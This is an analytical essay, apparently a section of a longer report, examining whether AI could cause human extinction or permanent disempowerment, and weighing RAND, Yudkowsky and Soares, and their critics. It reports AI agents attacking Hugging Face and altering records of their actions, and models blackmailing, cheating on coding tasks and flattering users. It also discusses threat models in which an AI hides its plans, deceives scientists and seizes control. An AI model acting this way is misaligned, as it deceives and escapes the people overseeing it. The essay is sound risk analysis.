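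Islands are the obvious refuges from a pandemic. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and nobody there died of influenza, while nearby Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared islands on features such as size, location and resources, and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. Such places could preserve millions of people, far more than any estimate of the minimum viable population. But the research concerns diseases that a closed border can keep out, so it doesn't show that islands would protect people from a planet that is too hot everywhere or from an attacker that can cross the sea.

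The number of refuges matters as well as their quality. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 communities isolate themselves and that each has only a 1 percent chance of lasting. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

At least one would survive in more than 99 percent of cases. The calculation fails if a single cause can destroy them all, as extreme warming or an AI that searched for survivors could.

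Survivors might also die out later without any further attack. The RAND report says there could be a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving population, because that population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. But ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending it in any year. At that rate, the chance over 10,000 years is about 1 percent. Survivors in a poisoned or overheated world might face a much higher rate, so the risk of later extinction depends on what the first disaster did to the environment.

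### Four things an AI would need

In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI that did not meet all four would fail.

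The requirement of an objective rules out accidents. An AI that started a nuclear war by mistake, or helped a careless researcher release a disease, would not go on to hunt for survivors. The requirement also rules out most malicious people, because hardly anyone wants the whole species dead. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out deadly attacks in the 1990s, came closer than most, but ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that even it aimed to spare its own several thousand members.

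An AI that already controls the world's industry could make the Earth uninhabitable through waste heat from its own growth, even if it had no aims concerning people. RAND's conclusion that extinction requires intent is therefore too strict for such an AI. That conclusion applies to the three threats RAND examined, in a world where people would otherwise notice the danger and respond.

An AI that knew how to make a weapon would still need control of physical systems to make it. It would have to obtain equipment and materials and carry out the work. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a biological weapon to building with Lego without instructions. The parts have to be assembled in the right order and under the right conditions, and one mistake can ruin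 the result. He adds that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too.

An AI might get people to do this work. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, points out in the same article that many scientists already talk to AI systems about their experiments. He can easily imagine a much smarter system tricking a scientist into making and releasing something dangerous. Soares suggests that an AI might not need to deceive anyone if it could use an automated laboratory.

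An AI that needs human help would find it harder to keep its plan secret, because every person it recruits might become suspicious or tell someone else. A plan that takes years also gives people more time to discover it. An AI that tried to cause extinction by deliberately warming the planet would have to hide large-scale chemical production from international monitoring until it was too late to reverse the effects. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter records of what they had done, but people still discovered the attack. Secrecy would be less of an obstacle for an AI that could conceal its actions better or had enough political power that discovery no longer mattered.

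The last requirement matters because killing people would also remove the workforce that keeps AI running. If a pandemic killed most power-station and data-centre workers, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the RAND report. The AI would then stop before it reached the isolated communities. To finish, it would need robots that could maintain its machines and build replacements. An AI that planned this far ahead might wait for companies to develop such robots, which they already have commercial reasons to do.

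Each requirement makes extinction harder than catastrophe. An AI that could win human help and stay hidden for a few months might cause a terrible pandemic but be unable to survive it. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capacities, perhaps unintentionally, and says it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone.

### Extinction after people have lost control

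A month after the RAND study appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that raises public awareness of such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of threat. An AI much cleverer than the researchers might find a method they had not considered.

RAND asked how an AI could kill people who were still able to resist. The Observatory's main objection is that an AI would take power first, which would require far fewer deaths. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI might also win control with propaganda, or steal money and hire people to help it. Once it was in control, the Observatory says, it could bring about extinction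 "by any means and over any timespan".

A comment below the post adds that there would be "no hurry", because people who had lost control would probably never regain it, and an AI could carry out its plan over billions of years. It also cites historical genocides, in which rulers with simple technology killed large numbers of people already under their control.

Time changes the problem of the last survivors. Take the 500 isolated communities again, and suppose that an AI finds and destroys each one with a 5 percent chance per year. The expected number left after t years is

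N(t) = 500 × 0.95^t

After 10 years about 300 communities remain, after 100 years about three, and after 200 years there is only about a 2 percent chance that any remain. The AI would therefore very probably succeed if it could keep searching for 200 years, but almost all the communities would survive an attack that lasted only a year. The model leaves out any new communities that survivors might found. If survivors did found them, the AI would have to destroy communities faster than new ones appeared for the expected number to fall.

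A critic in the comments replies that the Observatory has unfairly changed the question. RAND deliberately limited its study to methods that could kill everyone, and losing control does not make a nuclear weapon any more lethal. The critic accepts that nobody can reason as a superhuman mind would, but argues that even such a mind would have a limited set of tools. He says the Observatory should describe any tool it thinks RAND missed. The Observatory's side answers that control does make killing everyone easier, since a ruler can order some people to make weapons under a false pretext and then use the weapons on everyone.

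The Dutch example also has limits that the Observatory does not discuss. Germany could threaten to destroy more cities, but it lost control within five years, when the Allies ended the occupation. The surrender did not lead to the death of the whole population. An occupied country differs from scattered communities that the occupier has not yet found. The example supports the narrower claim that a ruler can gain control of many people by killing few of them.

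Much of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether an AI could kill everyone with the tools available now, while governments and other people could still fight back. RAND's findings make this look very unlikely. Present systems do not control the factories or weapons they would need, and they depend on people for power and repairs. Even in RAND's biological scenario, according to the Los Angeles Times, humans oversee and carry out the attack.

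The Observatory has the better argument on the second question, whether an AI with lasting control of the world could kill every human being. Such an AI would no longer have to hide. It could build whatever machines it needed to run without people, and it could search for survivors indefinitely. It would largely meet three of RAND's four requirements, and only the objective of killing everyone would remain in doubt. Even without that objective, the AI might cause extinction if its industry made the planet uninhabitable.

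This answer assumes that premise 5 is true, so extinction by this route can be no more likely than an AI gaining lasting control. The assumption also means that we can learn little about this route from humanity's resilience to plagues and wars. Those disasters ended or weakened with time, and none could change its methods to reach the people it had missed.

### Does AI already make biological attacks easier?

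Researchers have tested what current AI adds to a threat of mass death most closely in biology. They call this addition "uplift", meaning how much more someone can do with AI than with other sources of help. Hong and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with help from either AI models or only the internet. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, completing the core sequence of tasks.

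The result is reassuring about novices, but it does not show that AI was useless. Few people in either group completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the separate tasks. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more, although more knowledge alone does not give a novice the practical skill that Xing describes.

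AI developers judge their own models against thresholds of danger. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. For the risk of extinction, this judgement may matter more than the trial, because creating a disease capable of reaching everyone would be far beyond a novice's abilities. But the company was assessing its own product, and where it sets the threshold depends partly on how much help it considers too much.

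Evidence of misuse is harder to interpret. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a virus more harmful. The same research could also have helped develop vaccines. The case shows that people ask for such help, but not what the requester intended or how much the model would have helped.

Even large uplift from AI would raise the risk of catastrophe long before it made extinction likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic from 0.1 to 1 percent, and that one such pandemic in 10,000 would kill everyone. Both risks would then grow tenfold. Catastrophic pandemics would occur about once a century on average, but the yearly chance of extinction would rise only from one in ten million to one in a million.

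AI could also make a pandemic more likely to kill everyone, for example by helping an attacker make a disease more lethal. But the disease would still have to reach people who had isolated themselves, and help with designing it would do little to solve that problem. Help with finding survivors, or with keeping machines running after most people had died, would contribute more directly to extinction, but a laboratory trial with novices does not measure either kind of help.

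## Must the argument say how extinction would happen?

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND relied partly on the possibility that an advanced AI would find a way to kill everyone that no researcher had thought of. Critics see this kind of answer as the main weakness of the case for extinction risk. They think anyone who predicts the death of every human being should describe the sequence of events by which an AI system's actions would lead to it. Defenders reply that nobody can list a much cleverer opponent's moves in advance, and that predicting the result doesn't require such a list.

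### The missing route

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, July 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and grant that extinction by a rogue AI is "not an impossibility". But they deny that greater intelligence causes extinction by itself. They give the example of the Late Devonian period, about 370 million years ago, when plants spread across the land and changed the atmosphere, which may have helped to kill three quarters of all species. Many of those species were probably more intelligent than plants. Apart from humans, they know of no species that has wiped out a less intelligent one.

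Some argue that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. AI currently does none of these things to people. It depends on people for energy, chips and networks, it cannot hunt, and people decide how much it affects the climate.

The Devonian example refutes the idea that cleverer species naturally eliminate duller ones, but it doesn't show that intelligence would be useless to an AI that wanted people dead. It also gives some support to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The plants had no intentions, but they grew until the environment no longer suited other species, much as an AI's industry might.

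The argument from dependence is stronger. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognise that it needs people and to try to preserve them. It could do without people only once mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and data-centre construction all ran without human labour. They think this is a long way off, because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. RAND similarly concluded that, to cause human extinction, an AI would have to keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

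An AI that depended on human workers would have a reason to avoid human extinction, but not necessarily to keep everyone alive. If it needed 100 million workers, that need would give it no reason to spare the other 7.9 billion people. Dependence is therefore a better objection to predictions of extinction than to predictions of mass death, and it holds only until machines can do the work.

Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the risk seriously, also require a separate empirical or theoretical argument for each step from the first failure to the final outcome. They argue that an AI's exceptional performance on a cognitive task does not explain why people would fail to intervene, adapt or survive. They don't ask for a forecast of particular events, and they leave operational detail out of their own analysis to avoid helping anyone cause harm.

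### Could any evidence count against the claim?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a harsher charge in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, published in June 2023. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the world was entering a danger zone. He complained that people mostly answered only "You can't prove it won't happen!" SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he called their views "non-scientific" and said they were members of "apocalypse cults".

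Nobody can test a prediction of extinction by waiting, since nobody would be left to record that it was correct, but people can test its premises. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this more careful version of the objection against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the question. They say that a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should also predict something about today's systems, or it will be unfalsifiable in practice. They don't demand proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists.

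The evidence Yudkowsky and Soares give for alien motives includes present-day models that blackmailed someone in a test, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users to an extreme degree. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human behaviours. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch a system plotting to kill everyone.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face eight months later were trying to beat a scoring program. Both theories allow for this, since Barnett and colleagues had already named cheating for reward as one of the more plausible future risks, and people cheat on tests too. The attack therefore gives little reason to prefer either theory.

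Barnett and colleagues expect that, as AI becomes more powerful, there will be a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not conquer humanity. They argue that developers could find and repair faults during this period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect methods that worked on weaker systems to fail once an AI is strong enough to resist correction, and they think people will get only one attempt at that point.

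Weaker systems could behave well whether or not stronger ones will. The falsifiability objection is therefore strongest against the claim that success with weaker systems will not carry over to stronger ones, because the decisive test would come too late for anyone to use the result. The claim may still be true, but the lack of an earlier decisive test limits how confident anyone can be in it.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

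Yudkowsky and Soares use a comparison with chess to answer the demand that they say how extinction would happen. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they say they could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17, because they would have to play at least as well as it does. But they could easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals, even though its actions become harder to predict.

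In chess the inference is sound. The rules allow either player to win, experience shows that skill decides the game when the sides start equal, and the program plays to win. Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, notes that the best human players can no longer seriously compete with software on an ordinary laptop. Whether the inference also works for human extinction depends on whether these three conditions hold.

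Whether winning is possible matters because in some games a stronger player cannot beat a competent weaker one. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows a few simple rules can force a draw even against a superintelligence. Killing every human could be similarly impossible while people can still fight back, since RAND found no method that would clearly succeed. It looks possible for an AI with lasting control of the world, but such an AI would already have won the contest for power.

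Skill is less certain to decide the result outside chess. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of the book, argues that the weakest part of the book's argument is the claim that a superhuman AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone. Chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules, while generals and biologists have to discover much of what they need to know, often by slow experiment. The book's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", but the reviewer expects that even the cleverest designer would have to test living things to find out how they behave.

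Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas an AI trying to take over the world would start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies opposing it. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what such a disadvantage would do in chess. It uses Elo ratings, which measure players' strength. In the standard Elo formula, a player who is rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

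E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The post rates the chess program AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a grandmaster at about 2,500, so AlphaZero can expect to score 0.997 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The post values each pawn at about 200 rating points, so AlphaZero would lose its advantage if it started five pawns down. Without its queen, which the post values at about ten pawns, AlphaZero would play like someone rated 1,500 and could expect to score only 0.003.

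This estimate multiplies the value of one pawn by ten, which may not be valid, and a program trained to play from behind would probably do better. Still, it shows that a large advantage in skill does not guarantee a win when resources are very unequal. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a chess program cannot persuade its opponent to hand over a rook, whereas companies have commercial reasons to give AI systems increasing control. An AI might also cheat in ways that no chess program can. We therefore need some account of how the AI would overcome its initial disadvantage to predict who would win in the real world.

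The reviewer draws a comparison with the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win, but less brilliant political leaders kept control throughout, because building an atomic bomb or running a codebreaking programme needed the resources of a state. This is weak evidence about a rogue AI, since neither man was trying to seize power.

A person can also avoid losing to a chess program by running a copy of it and playing its moves. The reviewer therefore asks whether the best AI would be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, makes a similar argument in an interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and expects new discoveries to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. But the assistants would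 have to help people rather than join an AI acting against them. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents joined in, and at least one refused.

For extinction, the AI's aim is the hardest thing to establish. People know that the chess engine Stockfish is trying to deliver checkmate. In a passage from their book that Lawfare quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to succeed will also learn to want, but this leaves open what it will want. They call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict". If so, people could know that the AI will achieve its aim without knowing whether humans will survive.

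They can reply that power would be useful for almost any aim, so people can predict that the AI will seek control without knowing what it ultimately wants. This is a reasonable argument for takeover. Killing everyone would be useful for fewer aims, and whether an AI would do it depends on whether it would want the resources people need, fear what people might do, or care about them even slightly, all of which are disputed.

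Takeover also has precedents. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares a sudden loss of control to the 1973 coup in Chile, where the armed forces ended 46 years of democratic rule. President Allende could do little once the military had turned against him. The dictatorship reportedly killed thousands of people but governed the rest of the population. The coup shows that an established system can quickly lose control to a well-placed opponent, though this opponent already had an army. There is no comparable precedent for killing a whole species that can organise its own defence, so the chess analogy supports a prediction of takeover better than one of extinction.

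### An improbable story can illustrate a probable claim

Even if nobody can predict an AI's moves, people can write stories about them, and critics can point out what is implausible in each one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story in their book "isn't a prediction". They explain in *Resources for Part II*, also in the supplement, that each choice in a story may look plausible while the whole sequence is very unlikely. The outcome can still be easier to predict than the route if many routes lead to it.

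Showing that a detailed story is improbable doesn't show that the general claim it illustrates is improbable. Suppose a story contains eight details, each with a 60 percent chance of being right if the earlier ones are right. The chance that the whole story is right is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7 percent. But the general claim could have any probability from 1.7 percent to nearly 100 percent, depending on what happens in the futures where some detail is different.

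In one of several scenarios published in July 2025, AI companies automate most of their research during 2025. In late 2026, OpenAI still described people as central to its research. The scenario's dates are wrong, but its main events could still happen later.

A flaw weakens the argument more when it affects something that every extinction scenario requires. If one kind of engineered disease turned out to be impossible, an AI might use another weapon. But if no AI could keep its machines running without people, every scenario in which it outlives them would fail. Critics should therefore look for the requirements that the scenarios share.

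The general claim also needs its own support. An insurer can predict that a large city will have fatal road accidents next year without describing any of them, because it has records of past accidents, but nobody has records of superintelligent AIs. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book and not on the story. Those arguments are about whether developers can give an AI the right aims and how powerful it would become. If a reader finds them unconvincing, the claim that many routes lead to extinction gives no further reason to believe that it would happen.

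They also invite sceptics to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. But detail makes any story improbable, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic. If the implausibility of detailed stories doesn't refute the general claim that people will die, it doesn't refute the general claim that they will live either.

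Failing to find any convincing route is still some evidence that none exists. How much depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a workable route exists, and that a team searching for one would find it with probability s if it does. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a route exists falls to

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

If the team would have found 80 percent of workable routes, the chance falls from 50 to about 17 percent. If a superintelligence could use many methods that people would never think of, the team might have found only 10 percent of workable routes, and the chance would fall only to about 47 percent. RAND's failure to find a conclusive scenario should therefore reassure people more about present systems, whose tools they understand, than about a superintelligence. But the mere possibility of unknown methods doesn't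 raise the estimate above the original 50 percent. To raise it, defenders need some positive reason to think that such methods exist.

### Would people have chances to stop it?

Richards and colleagues see hope in the length of any route to extinction. They expect each major step, which they call a "checkpoint", to give people a chance to reconsider, because an AI would need people to build power stations, automate factories and connect weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker puts the argument more briefly, saying that the way to deal with a malevolent and all-powerful computer is not to build one.

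Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument in numbered premises. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, people would have to:

- build it;
- give up control of the resources it needs;
- develop a fully automated economy;
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- fail to shut it down when it became dangerous.

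If people can intervene at every checkpoint they meet, it follows that they can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues find only one of the five checkpoints promising, the decision whether to build the AI. They place the other four after superintelligence exists and think critics underestimate what it could do by then. It might earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, or break into military networks. It could keep copies of itself in many places, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. Swoboda and colleagues think people might be unable to turn such a system off. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and do that.

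This part of their reply has the same gap as the arguments it defends. They define superintelligence as being far better than people at almost everything, and infer that it would probably get around each obstacle. But an AI that made a fortune on the stock market would still have to use the money to build mines and chip factories that run without people. Full automation might also come before superintelligence, since companies have reasons to pursue it anyway. People would then see automation spread over years, though they might welcome each profitable step.

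To avoid building such an AI, people would have to recognise the danger beforehand and then cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that new abilities have appeared in models unexpectedly and that attempts to explain a model's inner workings can produce plausible but false accounts. METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which suggests that even when a developer defines a threshold in advance, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it.

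On cooperation, the paper cites the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, where one of the paper's authors works. The letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading laboratory complied. But a refusal to pause before any serious accident is weak evidence of what companies would do after one. OpenAI put significantly more effort into safety after the July attack, and a worse accident might produce a stronger response from governments as well as companies.

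Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that people *could* prevent a catastrophe, not that they will. Its relevance to extinction also depends on when people lose control. Extinction requires two steps that takeover does not: finding isolated communities and building machines that need no human workers. Each step gives people another chance to intervene if they still have power. If the AI already has lasting control, those steps may take centuries without giving anyone a real opportunity to stop it.

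### Routes that people have written out

Several researchers have described how extinction might happen. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote five short stories to answer the question "But how?" and sorted the stories by who, if anyone, intends to kill.

| Who intends to kill | Main events | Who dies in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and most jobs, and their economy takes over farmland | Most of the remaining people |
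| States | Automated drone fleets retaliate against each other until the war is global | Almost everyone |
| Companies | Robotics firms fight governments, and one of them releases a disease | Most people |
| Individuals | Small groups use AI and simulated worlds to rehearse an attack | Most people or everyone |
| AI systems | AIs win a war, keep the survivors content and build an economy that does not need them | Everyone |

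The five categories cover every possible case, because a mass killing is either intended or not, but this doesn't show how probable any of them is. Critch and Tsimerman also define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, so a story can meet their definition and still leave survivors. Only the last of the five clearly ends in extinction.

Each story takes at least one difficult step for granted. In the first, farming becomes unprofitable, but people who grow their own food don't need to make a profit, so the machines would also have to take their land. In the second, the drones keep fighting as people die, with no explanation of why the war would reach communities that have no part in it. In a third, the company that releases the disease has a vaccine for its staff, so some people would have a good chance of surviving. In a fourth, the individuals work out every problem in their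 plan by practising it in a simulation, which assumes the simulation can predict how billions of real people would react.

The story about AI systems explains the final killing better than it explains the takeover. An AI that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee into copying a more general AI for it. It then asks the copy to take over the internet, and the copy does. The story leaves out how the copy would get past everyone trying to protect their systems. Much later, the AIs use living things, including people, as fuel and building material, which gives them a reason to leave nobody alive.

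Critch and Tsimerman also describe *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues. It reaches a decision point near the end of 2027, after which humanity may or may not die out. In its "race" ending, developers continue with a misaligned system, which gains control of a robot workforce, kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones against the rest. The forecast gives far more detail about AI research and international rivalry than about these last steps. It assumes that the drones can find everyone the weapons missed, though finding them is the hardest part of causing extinction.

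In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the story begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable. Sable has a humanlike long-term memory, performs better when it runs on more machines at once, and reasons in numbers instead of words. According to AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, the most powerful models of the time lacked several of Sable's abilities but could plausibly gain them within a few years. Sable eventually wipes out humanity with an engineered form of cancer, targeting AI researchers first, according to *The end is nigh*, a Spectator review that calls the book's argument "not well developed".

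The story assumes that no rival AI is strong enough to help people resist. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that many companies might improve their systems at about the same pace. Their best guess is that one AI would pull far ahead of the others, as humans pulled ahead of other animals, but they also chose this version because it was easier to write. The story also takes place in a badly prepared world. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they suggest that governments could require DNA laboratories to check what they are making, and that people could make the internet much more secure. If this happened first, Sable would need a different plan.

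Chin takes a more formal approach and draws flowcharts for six kinds of catastrophic risk. He finds that arguments for a sudden loss of control usually treat catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence and leave out the physical steps. People who worry about this risk mostly want to prevent such a system or give it the right aims, so they have less use for a model of what happens afterwards. He had to base his own flowchart of this risk on a work of fiction in which an AI makes biological weapons and builds drones.

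That flowchart is the only one of the six that ends in extinction. The one for gradual loss of control ends with people losing their autonomy, after AI has taken their jobs and left them unable to afford basic necessities, and the one for biological and other weapons ends in mass injury and loss of life. Chin does not estimate how likely any of these routes is, and in the extinction flowchart he simply assumes that the weapons and drones would reach everyone.

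Most of these accounts need AI systems to control machines that can act in the physical world without human help. In accounts where the AI survives the people it kills, those machines must also maintain and replace themselves. Richards and colleagues direct their objection at this shared requirement, so rewriting one of the accounts would not answer it. Defenders of the accounts would have to show how an AI could obtain such machines before people stopped it, or why people would build them anyway.

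### How much detail is enough?

Asking for a working plan would be unreasonable, because nobody can know which method a future AI would choose, and a plan good enough to convince a sceptic might also help someone carry it out. But a defender of the argument can explain why each main barrier to extinction would fail without saying exactly how to overcome it. These barriers include AI's dependence on human workers, people's ability to intervene, and the difficulty of reaching everyone. How good the explanations must be depends on the claim being defended.

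Someone who claims only that extinction is *possible* needs to describe one route to it that doesn't contradict anything we know, and its steps may be speculative. Accounts in which AI systems gain control and then use everything on Earth for their own purposes probably meet this standard, even though they leave much out. Richards and colleagues already concede that extinction is possible, so the serious dispute is about how probable it is.

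Anyone who claims that extinction is *likely* also has to give reasons to expect every condition the routes share to hold. Suppose every route requires the same four conditions: an AI gains lasting control, it can operate without people, it has a reason to kill everyone, and it can reach them all. For the chance of extinction to exceed 50 percent, the probabilities of these conditions, each given the ones before it, must average at least 84 percent, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. Describing more routes does not lower this requirement if they all depend on the same conditions.

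For a near-certain claim, say 95 percent, the links must have an average probability of about 98.7 percent, which leaves an average chance of failure of little more than 1 percent per link. The argument then has to rule out nearly every future in which people fail to build the AI, keep control of it, or survive because it has no reason to kill the last of them, and showing that an AI might win doesn't do that. The prediction that Stockfish will beat an amateur meets this standard because a great many games support it. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds the AI, but even with that assumption, their stories and the chess analogy do not remove the other doubts.

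The four links do not all need the same kind of detail. If an AI had lasting control and could run its industry without people, it would have time to try many ways of killing everyone, so a defender of the argument would hardly need to say which would work. It is more useful to ask how the AI would gain that control, and why it would then kill people who could no longer threaten it.

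## Can the loss be permanent if people survive?

An AI that took control of the world might leave people alive, and a disaster caused by AI might kill most people but not all. Neither outcome is existential unless the loss is permanent. The main obstacles to rebuilding after a collapse would be hunger, distance and lost skills, while disempowered people trying to regain influence might face systems that kept them from power. An argument that the loss is permanent therefore needs different reasons in each case.

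### What rebuilding would take

Rebuilding would require enough people to sustain a population, a food supply, practical knowledge, usable materials and fuel, and enough social order for strangers to trade and work together. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave about 800,000 survivors, far more than the few thousand that a population probably needs, but they would have to find one another. Luisa Rodriguez considered a disaster of that size, among others, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). She thought extinction was unlikely to follow, partly because survivors could live on stored goods while they relearned how to farm. The world's grain stocks are roughly 800 million tonnes, and a person needs about a quarter of a tonne a year. A thousandth of the stocks would therefore feed 800,000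 people for four years, although spoilage and distance would limit them more than quantity.

Rodriguez was estimating survival, and people can survive for a very long time without cities or industry. Ord is fairly optimistic about rebuilding too. Farming and cities arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests they did not depend on a single lucky event. Survivors would also start with domesticated crops, books and refined metal in the ruins, none of which the first farmers had.

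William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). One of his examples is Hiroshima, whose population returned to its earlier level little more than a decade after the atomic bomb. But the rest of Japan could help Hiroshima, and survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outside help. MacAskill worries most about fuel, because the first industrial societies burned coal that lay near the surface, and people have already used much of it. Charcoal can replace coal for smelting iron, but making it takes a great deal of forest, so a second industrial revolution might be slower than the first.

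Social order is the hardest of these needs to assess. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people without ending its states, but no disaster has yet destroyed every government at once.

### A long collapse may still end

Suppose survivors have a chance r of rebuilding in any century and a chance e of dying out. If both chances are small and stay constant, the chance that they rebuild before they die out is about

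r / (r + e)

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is at most about 0.01 percent per century. At that level of risk, survivors with only a 1 percent chance of rebuilding in each century would still have about a 99 percent chance of rebuilding eventually, though it would take them 10,000 years on average. If the disaster had damaged the world so badly that they also had a 1 percent chance of dying out in each century, their chance of rebuilding would fall to 50 percent.

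The formula holds only if rebuilding is always possible. If there is a one in five chance that a lasting obstacle, such as a lack of fuel, makes rebuilding impossible, the chance of rebuilding is at most 80 percent, however long the survivors have. An argument that a collapse would be permanent therefore has to identify an obstacle that time does not remove.

Hostile AI systems could permanently prevent survivors from rebuilding. Plagues end and soot settles, but machines that kept operating could attack whenever survivors rebuilt a power station or a large town. To last thousands of years, the machines would need mines, factories and a power supply to repair and replace themselves. Otherwise they would probably break down within decades, and the survivors could start again. AI systems with these resources would hold effective power over the world, leaving survivors disempowered as well as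 poor. An AI-caused collapse is therefore most likely to be permanent if it is also a takeover.

AI could make recovery harder without attacking anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions relying on the same models or infrastructure may fail together, which would leave fewer intact places to help the others. Survivors might also have fewer skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will replace, even before it does. But survivors who kept a useful AI model running on a few computers would have a better source of instruction than any earlier society had.

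Kasirzadeh's accumulative path also ends in what she calls "unrecoverable collapse". According to Jedlička's (2026) summary in *Why do we need social singularity?*, the disruptions that lead to it include manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. Together they could explain why a modest shock might bring down a whole society, but not, by themselves, why survivors could not build another one, since they would not need to restore the same markets and networks.

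### How people could lose control gradually

A violent takeover is the kind of sudden event that Kasirzadeh calls "decisive". Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of control in which nothing has to collapse and no AI system has to plan to seize power. The economy might even grow faster than ever while people lose their influence over it.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why societies serve people's interests at all. They think the fact that economies, states and cultures cannot run without human work may matter more than people's votes and choices about what to buy. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who are willing to obey.

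Firms begin delegating decisions to AI because it is profitable. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments can decide faster than a rival whose managers check every choice. It can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and it pays no minimum wage or social security for the copies. Managers who would prefer to keep people in charge lose business to competitors who delegate to AI.

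As AI does more of the work, people lose income and bargaining power. A strike does not stop a company that can run without the strikers, and a boycott matters less when households buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. The early stages may give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

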